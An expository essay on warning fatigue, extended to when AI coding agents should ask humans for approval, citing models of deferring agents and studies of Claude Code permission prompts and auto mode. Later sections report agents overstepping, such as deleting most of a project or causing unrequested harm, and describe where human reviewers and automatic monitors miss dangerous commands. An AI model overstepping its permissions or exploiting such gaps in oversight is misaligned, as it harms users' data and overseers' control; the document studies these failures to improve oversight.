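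This differs from discounting and fatigue as defined here, because people may trust the source as much as ever and not be tired of hearing from it. They need to hear what would have happened if their luck had been worse, since a better record or fewer alerts would not help them. After the millennium plots of 1999, a review of how easily Ahmed Ressam might have got his explosives past the border could have made officials less confident in their defences.

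The effect of such a review may not last. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports that, over time, people come to think a failed attack was further from succeeding than they first thought. A service could also abuse the method by describing every quiet week as a narrow escape. It should call an event a near miss only if it has evidence of a real plot, such as explosives or captured plans.

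### Keeping score

A principal who knew how often a source's warnings came true could discount them by the right amount. People rarely know this, as the tornado surveys found, but a service could keep a record and share it. Mackie recommends making false alarm ratios and rates part of a warning system's performance measures. The record should also include attacks that came without a warning, because a service judged only on false alarms could improve its record by staying silent. Counting only missed attacks would instead encourage it to warn of everything.

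When warnings carry probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for forecasts. For each warning it takes the stated probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the attack came and 0 if it did not:

score = (p − o)²

The source's score is the average over all warnings, and lower is better. Suppose again that attacks follow 18 of 517 warnings. A service that gave a 3.5% chance each time scores 0.034, and one that claimed 35% scores 0.133, so the inflation is obvious. But a service that always put the chance at zero scores 0.035, almost as good as the honest one, although its principal would take no precautions and suffer all 18 attacks.

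For rare events, the record should therefore also show how much acting on the warnings would have saved. If an attack costs 100 times as much as protecting against it once, acting on all 517 warnings saves 1,283 times the cost of protecting once, after paying for the protection. If the warnings had put the chance of attack at zero, they would have saved nothing, because nobody would have acted on them.

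Publishing a track record could backfire with principals who act on warnings only as often as they expect them to be true, as most students did in the cockpit experiment. The published record should therefore include how likely a threat must be before each precaution is worth taking.

Secrecy keeps the public from seeing most of an intelligence service's warning record. Publishing the full record could also show an adversary which preparations the service had missed. A government can still keep a classified record for its own leaders, preferably maintained by someone who does not write the warnings.

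### How many warnings it takes to judge a source

Even a perfectly kept record may be too short to be of much use. Suppose a principal wants to know whether 5% or 10% of a source's warnings come true. In 300 warnings, the weaker source should have about 15 hits and the better one about 30. If the principal takes 22 or more hits as the sign of the better source, he or she will misjudge either source about one time in twenty. In only 20 warnings, the expected numbers of hits are one and two, and the likely ranges around them overlap too much to tell the sources apart reliably.

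The service in the example gives 517 warnings in 10,000 weeks, so it would take about 112 years to give 300. A principal who checked the record after every warning, and stopped once the evidence was strong enough, would need about half as many on average. That would still take more than fifty years, and the analysts, their methods and the enemy would all change in that time. Israel issued 578 specific warnings in 2005, a rate that would produce 300 in about six months, but the arrests and roadblocks that followed many of them would make the outcomes hard to score.

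The principal often doesn't need to know whether a source is right 5% or 10% of the time. The difference matters only when the loss is between 10 and 20 times the cost of protection. If protection costs a hundredth of the loss, warnings from both sources justify action, and if it costs a fifth, warnings from neither do. Larger differences in accuracy also show up much sooner. In the earlier example, ten false alarms in a row made it unlikely that a source was right 20% of the time rather than 2%.

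A service can build a track record faster by scoring the smaller claims in its warnings, such as a prediction that a unit will leave its barracks by Friday. With ten such claims per warning, 30 warnings would produce 300 results. The service could use these to check whether its informants know what the enemy is doing, but not to estimate how often enemy preparations end in an attack.

### Naming an action and the person to take it

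Many warnings fail even though the principal believes them, because nobody has prepared a response, as happened in the American domestic agencies in 2001. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on how people would respond to a nuclear power plant accident. They concluded that whether people protect themselves depends on what the warning contains and how it reaches them.

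When a warning names an action, the recipient does not have to work out what to do. Naming the person who should act keeps officials from assuming that someone else will. If the warning is weak, the analyst can also propose a modest precaution, because a principal who is offered only mobilisation may do nothing.

This remedy does little against the cry-wolf effect. The recommendations in Bolton and Katok's game named the action, and the player was the only person who could take it, yet players still complied less after wrong forecasts. Bolton and Katok also note that a recommendation that is right for one person may be wrong for another whose costs and losses differ. A public bulletin that goes to banks, schools and dams can't recommend the same action to all of them, but a briefer who knows what their principal can do, and at what cost, can give both a probability and a recommendation.

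A further difficulty in intelligence is that recommending an action can look like making policy. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* favours a transparent rule for deciding when to warn, based on probabilities and losses, because those who issue warnings have different stakes from those who receive them. If principals approved such a rule in advance, it would determine the action from the probability that analysts supplied.

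### The danger of warning less

None of these remedies helps a principal who is worn out by the number of alerts. Reducing fatigue requires fewer or shorter-lived alerts, such as those with expiry dates. The main objection is that a service that warns less often or hedges more will miss attacks.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) extends the cost-loss rule to allow for the possibility that people comply less as false alarms increase. A forecaster can then do better by taking compliance into account when choosing a warning threshold. The savings under full compliance in the example service indicate how much compliance would have to fall at a low threshold before a higher one did better. If a loss is 100 times the cost of protection, a principal who acts on every warning saves 1,402 units compared with never protecting over 10,000 weeks at a threshold of 1%, 1,337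 at 2.4% and 851 at 19%.

If the principal ignores some warnings at random, raising the threshold from 1% to 2.4% is worthwhile as long as he or she then acts on a share of warnings about 5% larger than before. Raising it to 19% is worthwhile only if that share grows by about 65%, which is impossible for a principal who already acts on more than 61% of warnings. A modest cut in warnings is therefore a reasonable risk, but a drastic one is justified only if the principal ignores a large share of them.

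The experiments give little reason to expect that reducing false alarms would greatly increase compliance. In the road-salting study, the version of the program that recommended salting least often did so only when the chance of freezing reached 40%. It had the lowest false alarm ratio, 53%, but students followed its advice less closely than that of the version with a 20% threshold, and very low false alarm ratios led to worse decisions. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that drivers lost more trust when a system failed to warn them than when it gave false alarms.

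Volcanoes provide similar examples. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to have been justified, although no eruption followed. The failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk instead of predictions. The American colour codes also presented alerts this way and still lost credibility, so the alert level has to be lowered as well as raised.

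Vague hedging can lead people to take more risks. In a temperature-forecast experiment in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, between 32% and 41% of participants made riskier choices when they learned that the forecaster had low confidence than when they heard nothing about confidence. In Bolton and Katok's game, by contrast, players took expensive precautions more often when they saw a probability. A principal who hears only "low confidence" has to guess whether the danger is greater or smaller than the forecast suggests, but can compare a 20% chance directly with the cost of acting.

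## When an AI agent should interrupt its principal

An intelligence analyst can warn a principal but cannot order a precaution. An AI agent can often carry out an action itself, so it can act, ask first or wait. Asking for approval is a warning in the sense used so far, because the agent is telling someone who can stop the action that harm may follow. If the action is harmless, the request is a false alarm.

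Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes a personal agent that notices three things at about the same time: an urgent warning about one of its user's work systems, several messages from relatives about something happening at school, and a health alert prompted by hours of sitting still. The agent should pass on the work warning at once, hold the health alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later. Interrupting the user three times would be poor judgement, even though the agent would miss nothing. If a relative wrote that a child was on the way to hospital, the agent should pass on that message first.

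### Acting, asking and waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and filled in the calendar if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds from expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wanted the appointment, and better if the user did not.

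The same reasoning applies to an agent whose actions may do harm. Suppose that an action gains 10 units if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful, that a question costs the principal 1 unit of time, and that the principal always recognises a harmful action. The average results are:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Act | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 8.95 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | 8 | 0 |
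| 95% | −94.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The agent should act if the chance of harm is below 1%, ask if it is between 1% and 90%, and drop the plan if it is higher still. The lower threshold is the cost-loss rule again, with the question as the protection. If p is the chance of harm, L the loss and c the cost of the interruption, asking is better than acting when

p × L > c

Horvitz's thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. LookOut let users set the thresholds and withdrew a question if they didn't answer it. An agent asking to delete files would have to treat no answer as a refusal.

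*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel 2013, written in 1999) applies the rule to email alerts. An alert's value is the loss it prevents by reaching the user before they would have checked anyway. If a message loses 1 unit of value a minute and the user will next check in 30 minutes, an immediate alert is worth 30 units. Suppose an interruption does 50 units of harm during a meeting and 5 while the user is browsing. If there is a 60% chance that the user is in a meeting and a 40% chance that they are browsing, the expected harm is 32 units and the alert should wait. If the chances are equal, the expected harm is 27.5 units and the alert should go out. The system estimates these chances from evidence such as the user's calendar, office sounds and keyboard activity.

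Horvitz and colleagues also consider combining several messages into one alert. If an interruption causes 32 units of disruption, a message worth 15 units does not justify one, but three such messages together are worth 45. The combined alert causes somewhat more than 32 units of disruption because there is more to read, and adding up the values overstates the benefit if the messages are about the same thing. An agent could group its requests in the same way whenever the actions can wait.

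### What one question costs the next

In both of these papers, the cost of an interruption depends on what the user is doing at the time. Neither counts the harm that an interruption does to the attention the user gives to later ones, which is what warning fatigue adds. Let r be the principal's reliability, the chance that he or she recognises a harmful action when asked about it. Let A be the extra loss to expect because later questions will get less careful answers. Asking is then better than acting when

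p × r × L > c + A

Suppose that 20 more questions will follow today, each about an action with a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The total expected loss from those actions is 100 units. If asking now lowers the principal's reliability on all 20 questions by two percentage points, A, the expected loss from that drop, is 2 units. The total loss from asking is then 3 units instead of 1, which raises the threshold for asking from a 1% chance of harm to 3%.

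The agent has to count A, the attention a question uses up, every time it asks, because the question tires the principal whatever the answer is. A resembles K, the harm that a false alarm does to later warnings, but K applies only when a warning proves false. If a question exposed a real danger, a principal who had been discounting the agent's questions would trust them more.

The size of A depends on the questions still to come. If rest restores the principal's attention, the last question before a break does almost no harm beyond the interruption itself, while the same question early in the day may do much more. An agent that shares its principal with nine others will underestimate A if it considers only its own questions, because most of the attention it uses up would have gone to the other agents' questions. The offices that raised their threat grades had a similar incentive, since each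 gained from inflating its own grades and all of them shared the damage.

As the principal becomes less reliable, the agent should also drop more plans instead of asking about them. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the agent should ask a fully reliable principal when the chance of harm is between 1% and 90%. Leaving A aside, that range shrinks to between 2% and 15% if the principal recognises only half of harmful actions, and to between 5% and 10% if the principal recognises a fifth. Above the range, the agent should drop the plan. An agent with an exhausted principal should therefore give up most of its risky plans, because the principal's approval would be weak evidence that they are safe.

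### An agent that assumes the worst

These rules need a probability of harm, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may be unable to estimate well. It cannot safely learn that probability by trying an action that might be disastrous. Researchers have studied idealised agents that instead learn from a mentor, which can be a person or a program known to be safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with a large set of hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem. At each step, it selects the most probable hypotheses until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case result among them, unless it defers to a mentor, who chooses the action instead. The agent always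 defers if every plan has a worst case of zero. Otherwise, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor according to their probabilities, and defers if they imply that the mentor would beat the worst case of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin.

Enough pessimism makes the agent avoid disasters that its designers never described. For any event that has not yet happened, such as the loss of all of a company's backups, one of the agent's hypotheses makes correct predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience cannot count against this hypothesis until the event occurs. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or, if it has no better one, defer to the mentor.

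Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − b) / w

where b is the share of belief that the agent considers and w is the probability it gave at the outset to the hypothesis that the event ends all reward. If w is 0.1%, considering 95% of belief guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a number above 1. Considering 99.999% lowers the limit to 1%. The proof covers only events that a computer can recognise within set limits of time and memory, and the mentor may still cause the event.

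They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They give no rate, so this could take days or centuries. The calculations are impractical except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain rates for a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward far below zero is possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or lower. The expected number of these safety deferrals stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

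The agent also hands control to its mentors for spells that start at random times, so that it can learn what they know. The chance that a spell starts at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at the thousandth step and 1% at the millionth. Over the first T steps, the number of steps spent in these spells grows in proportion to T^(2/3) log T, so their share of the total shrinks towards zero, but slowly. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a spell at the millionth step lasts about 23 steps, and mentors are still making about 19% of the choices. At the billionth step they are making about 3%. Few people could keep making that many choices for that long, though Ebtekar and Cohen also allow trusted AI systems to act as mentors.

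Their safety result is stronger than the earlier one. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent will certainly not cause the event before a mentor does. The loss has to double for each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. But nobody can compute this agent exactly, and its caution also rules out good results that the mentors could not achieve. The agent might also build a successor that lacks this caution.

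### Asking about the unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor for help, without using a long list of hypotheses. In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he or she would do in that situation. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance is the product of them all, so small risks compound quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

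Their first result is that, in general, if the share of rounds in which an agent asks falls towards zero, there are environments in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but there are enough of them to make catastrophe almost certain.

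The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. In both results, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk at most proportional to the difference between the situations. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot. Their agent mostly follows what it has learned, but it asks the mentor when the situation is too unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent now plans to take. It also asks some extra questions at random. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks and its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall to zero.

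In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result from safety to reward. In their example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It gets only one attempt and cannot tell which is which without help. They prove that, with a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

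How fast that share falls depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2025 version, the number of questions in T steps grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following shares:

| Dimensions | Steps with a question, out of a million | Steps with a question, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
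| 100 | 93% | 90% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They suggest that giving the agent examples to learn from at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions. Their agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are. They compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem.

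### If the mentor tires

In all of these models, the mentor's thousandth answer is as good as the first would have been in the same situation. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's choices depend on everything that has happened, so their model could include a mentor who got worse with use, provided that the agent's observations showed how often it had asked. The proofs would still hold, but the guarantees would be weaker because the theorems compare the agent with its mentor. The agent would match a tired mentor and avoid only what that mentor avoids.

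A mentor's mistakes from fatigue do more damage in models where the agent asks about unfamiliar situations, because the agent stores each answer and applies it to similar situations. In one dimension, the formula gives about 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps. If the mentor is wrong 1% of the time, the agent stores about ten wrong answers. If fatigue raises the error rate to 10%, it stores about 100, and it can rely on any of them in the roughly 9,000 steps when it doesn't ask.

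The agent also asks the most questions at the beginning, when every situation is new to it. The mentor is therefore under the most strain while giving the answers the agent will rely on later. The starting set of examples that Plaut and colleagues propose would help, because people could prepare it at their own pace.

If the mentor never tires, a designer who wants more safety can make the agent more pessimistic or quicker to treat a situation as unfamiliar. The extra questions take time but can't make the mentor's answers worse. But if the mentor does tire, extra questions beyond some point will make the answers worse.

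The mentor in these models also has to choose an action, whereas a person at an approval prompt usually only has to say yes or no to the agent's proposal. Saying yes without thinking is easier than choosing an action without thinking, so these models probably understate the problem for agents that seek approval.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models approval fatigue, the form that warning fatigue takes in people who have to approve an agent's actions again and again. An automatic filter scores each action that a coding agent proposes, lets the low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

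r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

Suppose that the capacity is 25 and that one dangerous action is equally likely to be anywhere among 100 requests. The reviewer is certain to catch it in the first 25 places. Over the next 40 places the chance falls from 98% to 20%, with an average of 59%, and in the last 35 it stays at 20%. The overall chance of catching it is

(25 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 35 × 0.2) / 100 ≈ 56%

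With only 50 requests, the reviewer never gets as far as the floor, and the chance is about 87%. But the filter that removed the other 50 may have let the dangerous action through without review. Halving the requests pays as long as the filter drops no more than about 36% of dangerous actions, because 64% of 87% is 56%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Requests that reach the reviewer | Chance of catching a dangerous action among them | Share of dangerous actions the filter can drop before sending all 100 is better |
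|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | |
| 75 | 67% | 18% |
| 50 | 87% | 36% |
| 25 | 100% | 44% |

The filter has to do better than chance. If it removed half the requests at random, it would also remove half of the dangerous actions, which is more than 36%, so the principal would be safer reviewing everything.

The model also gives a value for A. Adding a request near the start of the queue moves each later one back a place and makes 40 of their reviews two percentage points less reliable, a total loss equal to 0.8 of a fully careful review. Even if interruptions had no other downside, an early request would be worth making only if its chance of being dangerous was at least 80% of the average for the later ones. A request in 90th place does no harm to later reviews, because the reviewer's reliability is already at its lowest, but it also gets little attention. An agent that can hold back several requests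 should put the most dangerous ones first.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as installing software packages and deploying code, and deliberately included many hard cases. By Turan's own judgement, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never go ahead. A language model scored the risk of those that simple rules could not settle. The table shows the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

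| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without fatigue, by contrast, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the reviewer. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to each unnecessary request and 5 or 50 to each missed action, depending on how serious it was.

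Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of real reviewers. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make it better to hold some requests back, so the simulation is not evidence that people behave this way. The results also depend on how steep the curve is. If reliability fell by one point per review instead of two, the chances of catching the dangerous action would be about 72% among 100 requests and 94% among 50, and halving the requests would help only if the filter dropped less than 24% of dangerous actions. The curve also leaves out recovery, so 100 reviews in a day tire the reviewer as much as 100 in a month.

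The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is too generous but a less serious problem. If a fresh reviewer caught only 80% of dangerous actions and every other figure fell in proportion, the limit for the filter would still be 36%.

It is also unclear which actions the reviewer should catch. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A principal who has to approve actions they consider plainly safe may tire of the requests and start to discount them, so the filter should follow the principal's own view of risk.

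For future work, Turan proposes sending a request when the expected benefit of the review justifies the attention it uses, rather than whenever the risk passes a fixed threshold. This is the rule that includes A. To apply it, an agent would need a measured fatigue curve and an estimate of how many questions are still to come.

### Any missed question could be the catastrophic one

An agent that asks less often may skip the question that would have prevented a catastrophe, but a principal tired by frequent requests may approve the catastrophic action anyway. In the example with 100 requests, the reviewer approves the dangerous action 44% of the time. If a filter halves the number of requests but lets 10% of dangerous actions proceed without review, the total that get through, including those the reviewer approves, is about 22%, half the rate when the agent asks every question.

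The objection is more convincing if the filter is worst at recognising the most harmful actions. The 36% limit gives all dangerous actions equal weight. A filter might drop only 10% of them overall but half of the catastrophic ones, perhaps because nothing like them had happened before. With 50 requests to review, the reviewer would then catch about 44% of the catastrophic actions, compared with 56% if the agent asked about everything. Designers therefore need to test a filter separately on the actions that would do the most damage.

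An agent can also have a fixed list of actions it always asks about, such as irreversible ones. The principal's limited attention is a reason to ask about fewer routine actions, so that the listed ones get a careful review. If a reviewer can give full attention to 25 requests and a night's rest restores that capacity, the agent can send ten requests about listed actions and up to 15 others each day without exceeding it.

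A fixed list can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. For those, the agent could ask its principal whenever a situation is unfamiliar, even if it estimates that the risk is low, as Plaut and colleagues' agents do. It would still miss a new danger that looked familiar.

The agent can also take a more cautious action instead of asking. When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, a coding agent could move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them, which makes L much smaller and may remove the need to ask.

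The discouraging theorem about agents that seldom ask is the best support for the objection. But it concerns the worst case, in which the mentor's earlier answers help little in new situations and the agent has to keep asking at a steady rate for as long as it works. It also compares the agent with a mentor who never tires. A mentor like Turan's reviewer would end up catching only one dangerous action in five, so constant questions would not make the agent safe either. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where there is none, it may be better not to use AI.

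## What happens when people are asked to approve too often

Turan assumed the curve along which the simulated reviewer tired. In the second half of 2026, several groups published measurements of real people, most of them users of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. During a task, a coding agent stops to ask permission to run a command, and the developer approves or rejects it. A developer who checks only the finished code will not notice if a command has deleted data or exposed a password.

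### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A 97% approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%, but the rise since then could come from a better agent as easily as from more tired users.

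The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users do say no when they have something to judge. It does not show why, since plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand. A developer may also reject a plan just because they would rather do the job another way, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read requests closely, though perhaps the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more requests.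 The respondents were not a representative sample, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

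Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
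| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People rarely caught what the check missed. If a tester had reviewed every command as well, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check did equally well throughout. In the earlier example of an agent that could lose 100 units by acting, asking a perfectly reliable principal was worthwhile when the chance of harm was above 1%. If the principal catches only 17% of harmful actions, that threshold rises to about 6%, and if the principal catches 5%, it rises to 20%, even without counting the harm that asking does to later answers.

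However, most of the failure was present from the start. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early, before a long session could have tired them, approved it. They may have already had the habit of clicking through requests, or they may have had no reason to read them.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers worked in an environment built for the study. Suppose that reading a request takes five seconds and that the damage from a dangerous command would take a developer ten hours to repair. By the cost-loss rule, reading is then worthwhile if more than one command in 7,200 is dangerous. Even an alert tester had no such reason to read, because testers lost nothing if a practice project was wrecked. The 13.6% figure therefore probably understates the share of dangerous commands that developers would catch on a database their company depends on, though nobody knows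 by how much.

Low stakes cannot so easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were equally low early and late. But fatigue may not be the cause either. If the command did not appear at random times, the testers who saw it late may have included more fast clickers, who get through the most requests. Testers may also have been discounting, after learning from 50 harmless requests that the next one would probably be harmless too.

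On a real project, such a record would not justify stopping reading the requests. A developer who expects one command in 1,000 to be dangerous should learn almost nothing from 50 harmless ones, because at that rate a run of 50 would be harmless 95% of the time. The risk per command would still be well above one in 7,200. If developers with real work at stake stop reading after 50 requests, they have approval fatigue as defined here.

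Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the comparison also depends on which commands were chosen, and commands that are "clearly dangerous" to a person are probably among the easier ones for a machine to recognize.

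The evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes were real, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

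### What the automatic check misses

In auto mode, actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A fast filter examines the rest and is set to block uncertain cases. A slower review then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower review reduced false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

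When danger is rare, most alarms are false even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The full check blocks 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless ones, so 83% of its alarms are false. With the fast filter alone, 99% would be false. A person who received these alarms might well learn to ignore them, but most of the alarms go back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The false alarms take up very little of the user's attention because the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when the agent asks directly.

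The 17% is probably a better guide to everyday misses than the experiment's 11%, because it comes from actions that agents really tried to take. But with only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, as if "clean up the PR" were permission to overwrite the project's history.

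The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep themselves safe, but points out that the check still let through 11%. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. The test figures give his caution some support. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the check approved 116, about an eighth as many. If users responded to the check by giving their agents eight times as much dangerous work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

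### Two ways to lose an agent's deference

An agent that asks for approval is meant to defer to its principal. When people stop reading the requests, the agent still waits for an answer, but in practice they are deferring to it. If they turn the requests off, it acts without deferring to them first. Even the most tired testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked one dangerous command in twenty, but someone who never gets a request can't block any.

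People often switch approval requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many have also written their own rules about which commands can run without asking. About 5% of active command-line users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

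Fatigue is not the only reason people start approving actions automatically. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Some seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the work and interrupting when needed. That may be soon enough to stop a bad design but too late to stop a deletion.

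In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user was asked for approval but could not have told from the request what the command would do. One user turned off a protection against deletion so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

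The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, but that doesn't prove that switching off the requests is dangerous. If about a quarter of all sessions run that way, a quarter of the accidents would happen in them even if approval made no difference. The reports cover 13 different products and an earlier period, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable. The 31 uninformative requests are better evidence, because in those cases the agent asked and the answer was of no use.

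### A budget for questions

The obvious remedy is to make agents ask less. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, a study from October, tested eight AI models on customer-service and shopping tasks and limited each to one, two or three questions per task. They also measured how much attention the questions used. Each question has a score for how easy it is to read, e, from 0 to 20, and a score for how worthwhile it is, v, from 0 to 10. Its cost is

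1 + (1 − e/20) + (1 − v/10)

and the costs of all the questions in a conversation are added together. A clear question (e = 16) about something only the user knows (v = 9) costs 1.3 units. An equally clear question that the agent could have answered by looking at the order (v = 2) costs 2.0.

An AI model gave the scores. To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation that the formula rated as more burdensome to be more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their choice only 57% of the time, barely better than chance, while low scores for the questions' worth predicted it almost as well as the whole formula.

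The limits had these effects, compared with letting the agents ask as much as they liked:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

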